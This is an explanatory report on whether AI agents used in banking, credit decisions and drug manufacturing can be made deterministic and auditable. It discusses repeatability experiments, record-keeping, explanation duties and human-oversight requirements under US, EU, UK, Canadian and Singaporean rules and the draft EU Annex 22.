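# Auditability and Determinism of AI Agents in Regulated Finance and Medicine

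## What agents do and what determinism and auditability mean

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses each step, calls tools and uses the results until it reaches a decision or completes a task. A system is deterministic if identical input always produces identical output. It is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to work out afterwards what it did, whether that complied with the rules and who is responsible for it. Banks, insurers, hospitals and drug makers must be able to show how they reached a decision, and some of their rules also call for determinism. Agents are poorly suited to both requirements because they choose their own steps and may handle the same case differently each time.

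The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (an LLM is a large language model). OpenAI's definition focuses on what the user hands over, and Anthropic's on what controls the sequence of steps. Anthropic's is more useful to an auditor because an agent's steps can vary, and it may have consulted five databases or none. A program that only sends one question to a language model and prints the reply has no such sequence to examine.

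### One alert, two systems

Banks already use agents to investigate financial crime. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In May 2026, FIS, a supplier of banking software, announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent that it was developing with Anthropic and two banks, BMO and Amalgamated (FIS, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *FIS and Anthropic Collaborate to Enable Agent-First Banks*, the agent gathers evidence from a bank's core systems, compares it with known patterns of crime and passes the riskiest cases to human investigators.

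Raffi Khatchadourian of IBM built a small version of this job for the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). The agent receives the details of a transaction that has set off an alert. It has three tools: one fetches the customer's profile, one checks a name against a sanctions list (people and firms with whom the law forbids dealings), and one returns a numeric risk score. It must finish with one of three labels: escalate, dismiss or investigate.

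In an invented alert, a furniture importer that usually pays its suppliers about 10,000 dollars sends 48,000 dollars to a company it has never paid before, in a country known for shell companies, with the note "deposit, spring order". The language model reads the alert and writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes the next request. On one run, the agent fetches the importer's profile, which shows ten years of furniture imports, finds no match for the payee on the sanctions list, asks for a risk score and returns "dismiss". The agent's path is the ordered record of those calls, with their inputs and results. No programmer prescribed this path, and another run might check the importer's name as well as the payee's, or leave out the risk score.

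Some of this variation comes from the way language models produce text. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. At zero, it always picks the most likely one, but runs can still differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it and still saw agents succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. They point to causes such as rounding errors that depend on the order of the arithmetic, and the changing load on shared servers.

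A scorecard instead adds up points that someone has set in advance. Suppose a new payee counts 20 points, a high-risk destination 25 and an unusually large amount 30. (These numbers are invented too.) A total of 70 or more means escalate, less than 40 means dismiss, and anything in between means investigate. The importer's payment scores 75, so the result is escalate, and it will be the same next year unless someone changes the points. Anyone can check the sum and see that the same payment to a familiar payee would have scored 55, which means investigate. But the scorecard doesn't include the note about a spring order, and won't unless someone adds an item for it.

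Supervisors built their methods around software like the scorecard. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of trading agents, finds that the existing rules for algorithms and models rest on three assumptions. The first is that the logic behind a decision is written down where an inspector can read it. The second is that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day. The third is that a validated version does the same thing on the same inputs until someone makes a controlled change. Agents break all three assumptions. They have no written logic to inspect, they may carry memories from one session into the next, and they do not reliably repeat their decisions. The vendor of a hosted model may also update it, so that a bank no longer runs the version it tested.

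In many banks, software raises the alerts but people decide what to do about them, so comparing agents only with scorecards would make the older arrangement look more deterministic than it is. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US bank regulators' joint examination manual, describes a process that often begins with filters and thresholds. Staff then research the alert, and a person or committee decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. Two experienced investigators might well disagree about the furniture importer. The regulators call the reporting decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tell examiners to concentrate on the process behind it.

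### Four meanings of determinism

People who ask for a deterministic agent may mean any of four things, and an agent can satisfy one while failing another.

The strictest form of determinism is identical text, where every word of the output is the same on every run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that older models' final wording matched exactly in under 5% of comparisons, even where the agents had called the same tools in the same order. This hardly matters for a one-word label, but it matters more when the text becomes part of the official record, as with the narrative in a bank's report to the authorities.

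Two runs reach an identical decision if they give the same label, even if the wording around it differs. Decision repeatability is how often repeated runs on the same case reach the same decision.

Identical path means that the agent takes the same steps to reach its result. Path repeatability measures this, and the measurement depends on how much of the path one compares. Khatchadourian separates several levels: which tools the agent calls, their order, the arguments it passes to them, and the results they return. Changing the order of two independent lookups is probably harmless, but running the same lookup on a different customer probably isn't, and comparing only tool names would miss that difference.

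An agent can reach the same decision on every run without following the same path. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later set of experiments, gives an example from July 2026 in which Claude Sonnet 5 dealt with an error in financial data. On all three runs, the agent called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. On the first run, however, it searched the file of past fixes with a term that matched nothing. On the other two, it used a slightly different term and retrieved an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation, so only those two decisions had precedent behind them. In these experiments, decisions agreed about 95% of the time, but full paths agreed only about half the time. In an example from the earlier experiments, an older model quarantined a faulty trade price on all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person on only one.

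Whether such a difference matters depends on the task. Suppose two runs both dismiss the importer's payment, but only the first checks the payee against the sanctions list. If the bank's policy requires the check, the second run broke the policy, and a reviewer who compares only the decisions will miss the violation. Conversely, in the earlier experiments Khatchadourian found three alerts on which a model called the same tools in the same order every time but the recorded decision changed.

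The last meaning is identical treatment of cases that differ only in irrelevant ways. An agent that advises on drug doses should respond the same way to 0.5 g and 500 mg. The importer's alert should have the same outcome whether the payee is listed as "Limited" or "Ltd". Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately from repeatability, by rewording instructions ("cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan") and by changing date formats or the order of data fields. Strict determinism does not ensure this kind of consistency. A program that compares names letter by letter is deterministic, but it will catch a sanctioned firm under one spelling and miss it under another.

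### How small variation adds up

An agent's path repeats only if every step does. Suppose an agent takes ten steps on an alert, and each has a 0.98 chance of matching the corresponding step of an earlier run. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten match is 0.98^10, or about 82%. A bank that reran 1,000 such alerts would see a different path on roughly 180 of them. With thirty steps, the chance of a full match falls to about 55%. For a ten-step path to repeat 99% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.9% of the time.

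Real steps are not independent, since the result of one lookup shapes the next request, but the estimate still holds up fairly well. If 0.98 is the chance that a step matches given that every earlier step matched, the multiplication is exact even without independence. If 0.98 is each step's overall rate, the chance of a complete match lies between 80%, when no run contains more than one mismatch, and 98%, when all the mismatches fall in the same runs. Experiments in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) support the general trend, since tasks that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions across repeated runs.

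The number of runs has a similar effect. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three independent runs of this agent all agree 73% of the time, but eight all agree only about 43% of the time. A claim that an agent "always" gives the same decision therefore means little without the number of runs.

### What an auditor may want

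Six months after the importer's payment, a bank examiner, the bank's audit department, or perhaps the importer may have questions about it. They may want any of four things.

Reconstruction means establishing what happened from stored records, without running the system again. Ren and colleagues' test is whether a reviewer can recover, from the records alone, the decision's inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention.

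Another is replay, which means running all or part of the past decision again with the recorded inputs and tool results held fixed. In a rerun, by contrast, the agent handles the case again with live tools. The sanctions list and the customer's profile may have changed by then, so a different decision could come from the new facts or from the agent. Replay rules out new facts as the cause, but the recording contains results only for the tool calls the agent made the first time. If the agent makes a different call during replay, whoever runs the replay needs a rule for what to do.

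The importer is more likely to want a reason they can contest. If told "The payee's name matches a firm on the sanctions list," the importer can reply that the payee is a different firm. They have nothing specific to dispute if told only "Our systems identified elevated risk."

And somebody will ask for a named responsible person, with the authority to make the decision and the duty to answer for it.

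Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting the others. According to the FFIEC, US banks must keep suspicious-activity reports and supporting documents for five years but may not tell the customer that a report exists. A bank can therefore have a complete record and still be unable to give the customer any reason. It can also have a responsible person but very little record. Regulators confirmed in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file a report, in answers published by the credit-union regulator NCUA (2025) and others.

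Agents add further ways for a system to meet one demand without meeting another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then obtains sensitive data from an outside service. If the log holds only the second agent's call, an auditor can see what happened but cannot trace who initiated it. The paper also points out that a record may contain too little information to determine whether an agent complied. Suppose the log of the importer's case shows that the agent ran a sanctions check but omits the name it checked. An auditor then cannot tell whether the agent screened the payee or the importer, however many other events the log contains.

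Repeating a run successfully does not prove that its record is good. In one *DFAH-Bench* experiment, Khatchadourian deleted the same calls from the records of repeated runs, and the records still matched perfectly. Conversely, a bank may have an excellent record of a decision but be unable to replay it because the vendor has withdrawn the model.

An agent's stated reasons need the most care. The agent will readily produce a fluent explanation of why it dismissed the alert, but that explanation may not reflect what caused the decision. Ren and colleagues rank stated reasoning as the weakest kind of evidence and treat it as a claim for the auditor to test against other records.

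### Four positions

Finance and medicine have four competing approaches to the conflict between agents and these demands. The most cautious keeps language models out of critical decisions and leaves those to software that behaves the same way every time. Another makes the agent itself repeatable by controlling the model, its settings and the machines it runs on, so that the same case gives the same result. A compromise uses fixed logic (programmed rules, formulas or workflows that a person can read and test) for the critical steps and lets the agent decide how to do the rest. Critical steps are those where an error directly affects a patient, a customer's rights or money, or the integrity of required records. The most permissive approach accepts that agents' behavior varies and relies on testing, monitoring and good records to keep them accountable.

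Their supporters disagree about whether the law requires identical output for identical input or only a sound account of each decision. They also disagree about whether repeatability improves decisions, since an agent can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. The burden of fixed logic is in dispute too, since someone has to write and maintain the rules, and the rules miss whatever their writers did not foresee, such as the importer's note about a spring order. The remaining question is whether stated reasons and human reviewers can be trusted. A complete, signed file may prove little about a decision if the stated reasons do not reflect what caused it, or if the reviewers approve whatever the agent gives them.

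## What financial rules require of automated decisions

Major financial rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore call for records of automated decisions, reasons for them, and people who can intervene. None of these rules appears to require that a system give identical output for identical input. Annex 22, a draft EU rule for drug factories, would come much closer to requiring this. A bank that insists on a deterministic agent is choosing one way to meet the financial rules, and its regulator may well accept another.

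The main questions about each rule are whether it requires identical output, a record good enough to reconstruct the decision, specific reasons or a human decision, and whether a regulator or a court can enforce it. The answers depend on the job as well as the country. Lending to a person is subject to much stricter rules than investigating a company's payment. Suppose the furniture importer's owner applies to the same bank for a personal loan of $20,000. An agent reads the application, fetches the owner's credit history, gets a credit score from another program and recommends refusal.

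### US guidance on models

For fifteen years, large US banks managed their models under guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In the guidance, known by its Fed number, SR 11-7, the regulators told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one worked, and have people independent of the developers check, or validate, it. State of AI, an online reference site, lists three parts of validation: conceptual soundness (whether the method suits the job), ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what later happened. Banks conventionally repeated the review every year. SR 11-7 contained no numerical thresholds.

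SR 11-7 called for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates, its limits and its assumptions. Such documentation helps a reviewer judge whether a bank should use a particular credit score at all, but it doesn't show what happened to an individual applicant. SR 11-7 also did not require identical output from repeated runs. Banks operating under it ran simulations that draw thousands of random numbers, for example to estimate trading losses, though they could make a simulation repeatable by fixing the number that starts the random sequence.

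The guidance weighed on banks almost as if it were law, though it never was. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, it led to heavy spending on validation cycles and documentation, and there were complaints that it was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually.

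On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It keeps the three parts of validation and "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Its other provisions are looser. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, a bank may rely on interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The agencies write that documentation "helps to support" good management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets, and they promise not to criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

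SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". It also narrows the definition of "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition no longer covers simple arithmetic or deterministic rule-based software that doesn't apply such theory.

When an agent combines several kinds of software, SR 26-2 may cover only some of them. The program that computes the owner's credit score is a model under the guidance if its weights came from statistical analysis and it is complex enough. The agent that reads the score and recommends refusal is outside the guidance. So is the scorecard that added up points for the importer's payment, because someone simply chose the points. A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully for the score and have no federal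 model guidance for the step that turns the score into a recommendation.

Agents are still subject to supervision. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, banks' own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on anything the guidance does not cover. American Banker, a trade newspaper, concluded that bankers would have to resolve many of the questions about agents themselves. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, an area where banks such as FNBO already use agents.

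The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, announced that the agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for comments, usually before an agency writes guidance. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's analysis dated July 9, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not seem to have published it by early December.

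Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports in Quartz that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination. Examiners ask about its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, but as of the summer they were mostly gathering facts and had not mandated particular practices. State supervisors have published their own examination questions and risk tiers, according to American Banker (2026).

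### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including agents. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary fraud filters as well as the most advanced agents.

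The framework creates no enforceable standard. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess their own AI. Almost every suggestion in it is something a bank "may" do. Banks will probably still read it closely because it lists what an examiner might bring up.

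Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. (This is a looser use of "agent" than usual, since a program that follows rules doesn't choose its own steps.) A program that can move money may therefore need strong controls even if it is deterministic.

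The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the factors, which include a decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers, the system's autonomy and permissions, and how well anyone can explain the result. On those factors, an agent that summarizes the importer's payment for an investigator would presumably rank as lower risk than one that can dismiss the alert.

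The framework suggests that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for agents, but that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to a system's non-determinism, rate of change and dependence on outside vendors. The OCC treats variable output as a reason to test differently and does not propose to ban it. The appropriate rigor of testing depends on how much is at stake. For monitoring, a bank may set thresholds that allow for expected variability, and may look for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as measure average performance. Looking for rare events matters for agents because one that skipped the sanctions check on 1 alert in 500 would still have excellent average performance.

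The framework places documentation and auditability under "assurance", along with testing, vendor risk and internal audit. Assurance here means evidence that the controls on a system still work. One of the framework's more useful suggestions for an auditor, listed under "purpose", is that before deployment a bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review its work. A reviewer can then compare the agent's path with these written limits. Without them, a reviewer who has the complete path may still be unable to tell whether the agent did something it had no permission to do.

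Human review also depends on the stakes, and the framework does not require it for every decision. The framework distinguishes human-in-the-loop control, where a person approves an output before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop control, where a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The OCC's framework acknowledges that a bank has the same legal obligations when it uses an agent. The most important one for the importer's owner is the duty to explain a refusal of credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, impose this duty on every US lender, and applicants can sue over violations.

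A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A reason such as "insufficient length of employment" is specific enough, if it is true. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

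This last requirement is hard for agents to meet. Suppose the agent checked the owner's employment history on the run that led to the refusal, but would skip that check on half of all runs. A rerun might produce sensible reasons that had nothing to do with the original decision. The lender needs to know what the agent retrieved on the original run, so Regulation B gives it a strong practical reason to keep a record of the agent's path, although the regulation doesn't mention paths. Lenders must keep applications, the information they used to evaluate them and the notices they sent. For consumer credit, they must keep these records for 25 months. Even a complete path doesn't show which of the retrieved facts caused the refusal, and the agent's stated reasoning may not show it either.

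The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, wrote in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its credit decisions. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that lenders may not pick the nearest item on its sample form when the true reason is something else. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" might be too vague.

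The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, and the standing of the two circulars has been less clear since then. RiskTemplate (2026), a site about compliance paperwork, still treated the 2023 circular as current in April 2026. The uncertainty has limited practical importance because the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars interpret, would still require specific reasons without them.

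Neither the Act nor Regulation B requires a human decision or identical output. Their ban on discrimination by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics comes closest to requiring identical output. Examiners look for discrimination partly by comparing the files of similar applicants. If an agent approves one of two nearly identical applicants and refuses the other by chance, the lender will have to explain the difference, even though it doesn't prove discrimination. An examiner is unlikely to accept random variation in the model as an explanation if the refused applicants turn out to belong mostly to one group.

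### Records at securities firms

Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must follow unusually detailed record-keeping rules. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records a firm must create, such as details of each order. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them, often three or six years, and in what form.

Rule 17a-4 is meant to protect records from tampering after they are created. For decades, it required firms to store electronic records so that nobody could rewrite or erase them. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms may instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the identity of whoever made it, so that they can re-create the original record.

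The SEC's recordkeeping rule does more to govern how firms store records than to ensure that they record the steps an agent took. If an agent sends a customer a message about a bond, the firm generally has to keep the message as a business communication, but the database lookups that led to it may not fit any of the listed categories. The firm could then store everything the SEC requires, in the right format, and still be unable to reconstruct why the agent chose that bond. The rule does require firms to be able to re-create the original record, but this is different from replaying the decision.

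The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC, warned in its 2026 annual oversight report that agents' multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, which complicates auditing. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to restrict what agents can do, and where a person must be involved. For generative AI in general, its suggestions included logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use at any time.

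The report is advice and creates no new requirement, but FINRA's supervision rule binds firms to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance, whatever technology they use. A firm that can't trace what its agents did would struggle to show that it supervised them.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive binding law on the subject. It applies its strictest duties to uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are evaluating individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the importer and its bank were in the EU, the owner's loan application would count as high-risk, but the investigation of the company's payment probably would not. Neither would a business loan to the company or an insurance policy for its vans.

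A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and allow monitoring by the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) and the deployer (the user, such as a bank). The Act does not list what an agent's log should contain. Recording every tool call with its inputs and results would seem to serve these purposes, while a log with only the time and the final label would be hard to justify. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail.

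Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That minimum alone could be too short if an examiner first asks about a decision half a year later. But banks and insurers must keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, often for longer.

The Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and must be aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. The Act does not require a person to make every decision, so the Act alone would not stop a bank from letting an agent refuse loans if suitable people oversaw the agent and could intervene.

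People harmed by a bank's decision will have a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the bank relied on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The Act's closest requirement to determinism is that high-risk systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. This requires steady quality. An agent that is right on 97% of loan applications every month would seem to comply even if a few individual results changed between runs. A deterministic system might not comply if its accuracy fell as the economy changed. A court could perhaps read the requirement more strictly, but the text does not mention identical output.

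These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to credit and insurance from August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI that forms part of products already subject to EU safety law, including many medical devices, the date moves to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Agents may lose this exemption fairly quickly, because developers often replace the underlying model. Once the duties apply, violations can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

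### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The law gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

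Since a Court of Justice ruling in December 2023, it is harder for a bank to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" after an agent recommends refusal. A German woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA, a credit agency, for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have owed her no explanation, and the bank might not have known how the score was calculated.

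The case concerned an outside agency's score, but its reasoning seems relevant to agents too. If an employee almost always follows an agent's recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. Evidence in such a case could include how often employees override the agent and whether they have the time and information to do so.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed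 the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which then balances the two sides' rights.

This kind of explanation is easy to produce for a scorecard but harder for an agent whose decisions vary between runs. Suppose that an agent refuses the owner's application on 80% of runs and that a higher income makes no difference. A bank that reran the case once with a higher income would have a 20% chance of seeing an approval, and might then wrongly tell the owner that income was the problem. To avoid this, the bank would have to run both versions many times with the tool results held fixed, as in a replay, and compare the refusal rates. Repeatability would make the legally required explanation much easier to produce, although the law does not require repeatability itself here.

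### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada has taken the opposite approach from the United States. Guideline E-23, from the financial supervisor OSFI, takes effect on May 1, 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning and does not exclude agents. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and manage it from design to retirement, with closer scrutiny of riskier models. The risk rating depends partly on a model's degree of autonomy. The guideline does not have the force of a statute, but OSFI can press an institution that falls short.

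In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, SS1/23, have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. They too are supervisory expectations. The principles don't focus on agents, but their definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a label such as "escalate" can count as a model's output. SR 26-2, by contrast, covers only methods that produce quantitative estimates.

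UK data protection law has become more permissive than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets firms make significant decisions fully automatically in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Firms must tell people about such decisions, let them make their case, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A decision is exempt from these provisions only if a person was meaningfully involved in it, so clicking "approve" without reviewing the decision is unlikely to be enough.

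In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, explicitly covering generative AI and agents. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to these ratings, including testing, human oversight, explainability and monitoring. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk.

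In the table, "record" means one that would help to reconstruct an individual decision.

| Rule | Identical output? | Record? | Specific reasons? | Human decision? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | No | Documents the model, not each decision | No | No | No, and excludes agents |
| US: OCC framework, November 2026 | No | A point for examiners to consider | No | Depends on the stakes | No |
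| US: Regulation B (credit) | No | Application and information used, 25 months for consumers | Yes | No | Yes |
| US: SEC Rule 17a-4 | No | Protects listed records, which may omit the path | No | No | Yes |
| US: FINRA report for 2026 | No | Suggests tracking agents' actions | No | Suggests deciding where to involve people | No |
| EU: AI Act (personal credit, life and health insurance) | No | Automatic logs, at least six months | Main elements of the decision, on request | Oversight, but not approval of each decision | Yes, from December 2027 |
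| EU: GDPR | No | No specific log | How the person's data led to the result | Limits solely automated decisions | Yes |
| Canada: E-23 | No | Mainly documents the model | Explainability according to risk | Depends on risk | Supervisory expectation, from May 2027 |
| UK: SS1/23 | No | Mainly documents the model | No | No | Supervisory expectation |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | No | No specific log | Information about the decision | On request | Yes |
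| Singapore: MAS proposal | No | Documentation according to risk | Explainability according to risk | Oversight according to risk | No |

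## What medical and pharmaceutical rules require of automated decisions

The clearest demand for determinism in either finance or medicine is in Annex 22, a six-page draft on the use of AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates from Europe and elsewhere, published it in July 2025 as a proposed addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. As written, it would keep language models, and therefore agents, out of critical steps in making a drug.

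Annex 22 is still a draft and covers only manufacturing, so it does not apply to a doctor who asks an agent about a patient's treatment or an insurer that uses one to review claims. The main US rules for those uses require a qualified person, a record or a reason, and none appears to require identical output for identical input.

### What the draft would allow

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to models that learned their function from data and that manufacturers use in critical applications, meaning those with "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". The draft excludes software that follows explicitly programmed rules, which comes under the PIC/S guide's older Annex 11 on computerized systems.

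Suppose a factory makes tablets for high blood pressure. A camera photographs each tablet, and an image model trained on earlier photographs classifies it as "accept" or "reject". This use is critical because a cracked tablet may deliver the wrong dose.

The model must be static, which means that the numbers it learned in training stay frozen while it is in use. It must also be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. A model that is retrained every night could give repeatable answers during the day without being static, and a frozen language model isn't deterministic if the software picks its words partly at random. The draft advises that models that fail either condition "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and it repeats this advice for generative AI and large language models by name.

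This wording leaves it unclear whether making an agent repeatable would satisfy the annex. The draft presents the exclusion of language models as a consequence of the two conditions, so a manufacturer whose model gave the same output every time could argue that the reason for excluding it no longer applied. An inspector could reply that the text excludes language models as a category. The draft also requires identical outputs without specifying whether every word must match or only the final label.

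Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft does not mention agents. An agent built on a language model is still generative AI, so the draft's exclusion of generative AI covers it.

Language models may do noncritical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. An agent could probably draft a training presentation. It is harder to classify an agent that summarizes past equipment faults for an investigator who decides whether to release a batch. The agent affects the product indirectly, but an omission from its summary could lead the investigator to release a bad batch.

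EU law requires manufacturers to follow the principles of good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors use the GMP guide to judge whether they do. Annex 22 would be part of that guide, so a factory that ignored it would risk an adverse inspection even though the annex would not be a statute. As Drapeau notes, factories outside the EU must also meet EU GMP if they export to the EU.

### Testing, explanations and human review

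Most of the draft concerns how to test and control the models it allows. Before testing begins, an expert in the process must approve a description of the model's task, including rare variations in its input, and set the performance the model must reach. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory that wants to replace human inspectors has to know how many cracked tablets they miss.

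The test data must cover the full range of expected inputs, with enough samples in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. The draft gives no numbers, but meeting this requirement can take many samples. Suppose a model must catch 99% of cracked tablets. If it catches all 100 cracked tablets in a test, its true rate could still be as low as about 97%, because a model with that rate would catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100). To support the 99% figure at the usual 95% confidence, the model would have to catch every cracked tablet in a test of about 300.

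Manufacturers must also keep test data away from the people who develop the model. Anyone who has had access to the test data should not help train the model, or should do so only alongside a colleague who has not had access. The aim is to measure how the model performs on new tablets, since it can score well on familiar ones by memorizing them.

The draft requires statistical explanations. During testing, the system should record which features of the input contributed to a decision. Where applicable, it should use a method such as SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, or LIME, which approximates the model's behavior around one case with a simpler model. A heat map could show that the tablet model was responding to a shadow on the conveyor belt instead of the crack. Someone must review these features before approving the test results. The draft does not require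 an explanation for every tablet the model later rejects.

The system should also log the model's confidence in each test result where applicable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided".

Once the model is in use, staff must document and assess any change to it, the surrounding system or the process, and decide whether to test again. This change control also covers the physical objects the model examines, so a new tablet color could require a new test. The manufacturer must also watch for unauthorized changes, falling performance and inputs that drift away from those in the test.

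A person does not have to approve every output of a fully tested model. But if the manufacturer has tested a model less because an operator makes the final decision, the manufacturer must monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the operator's reviews. For a critical process, the operator may have to check every output.

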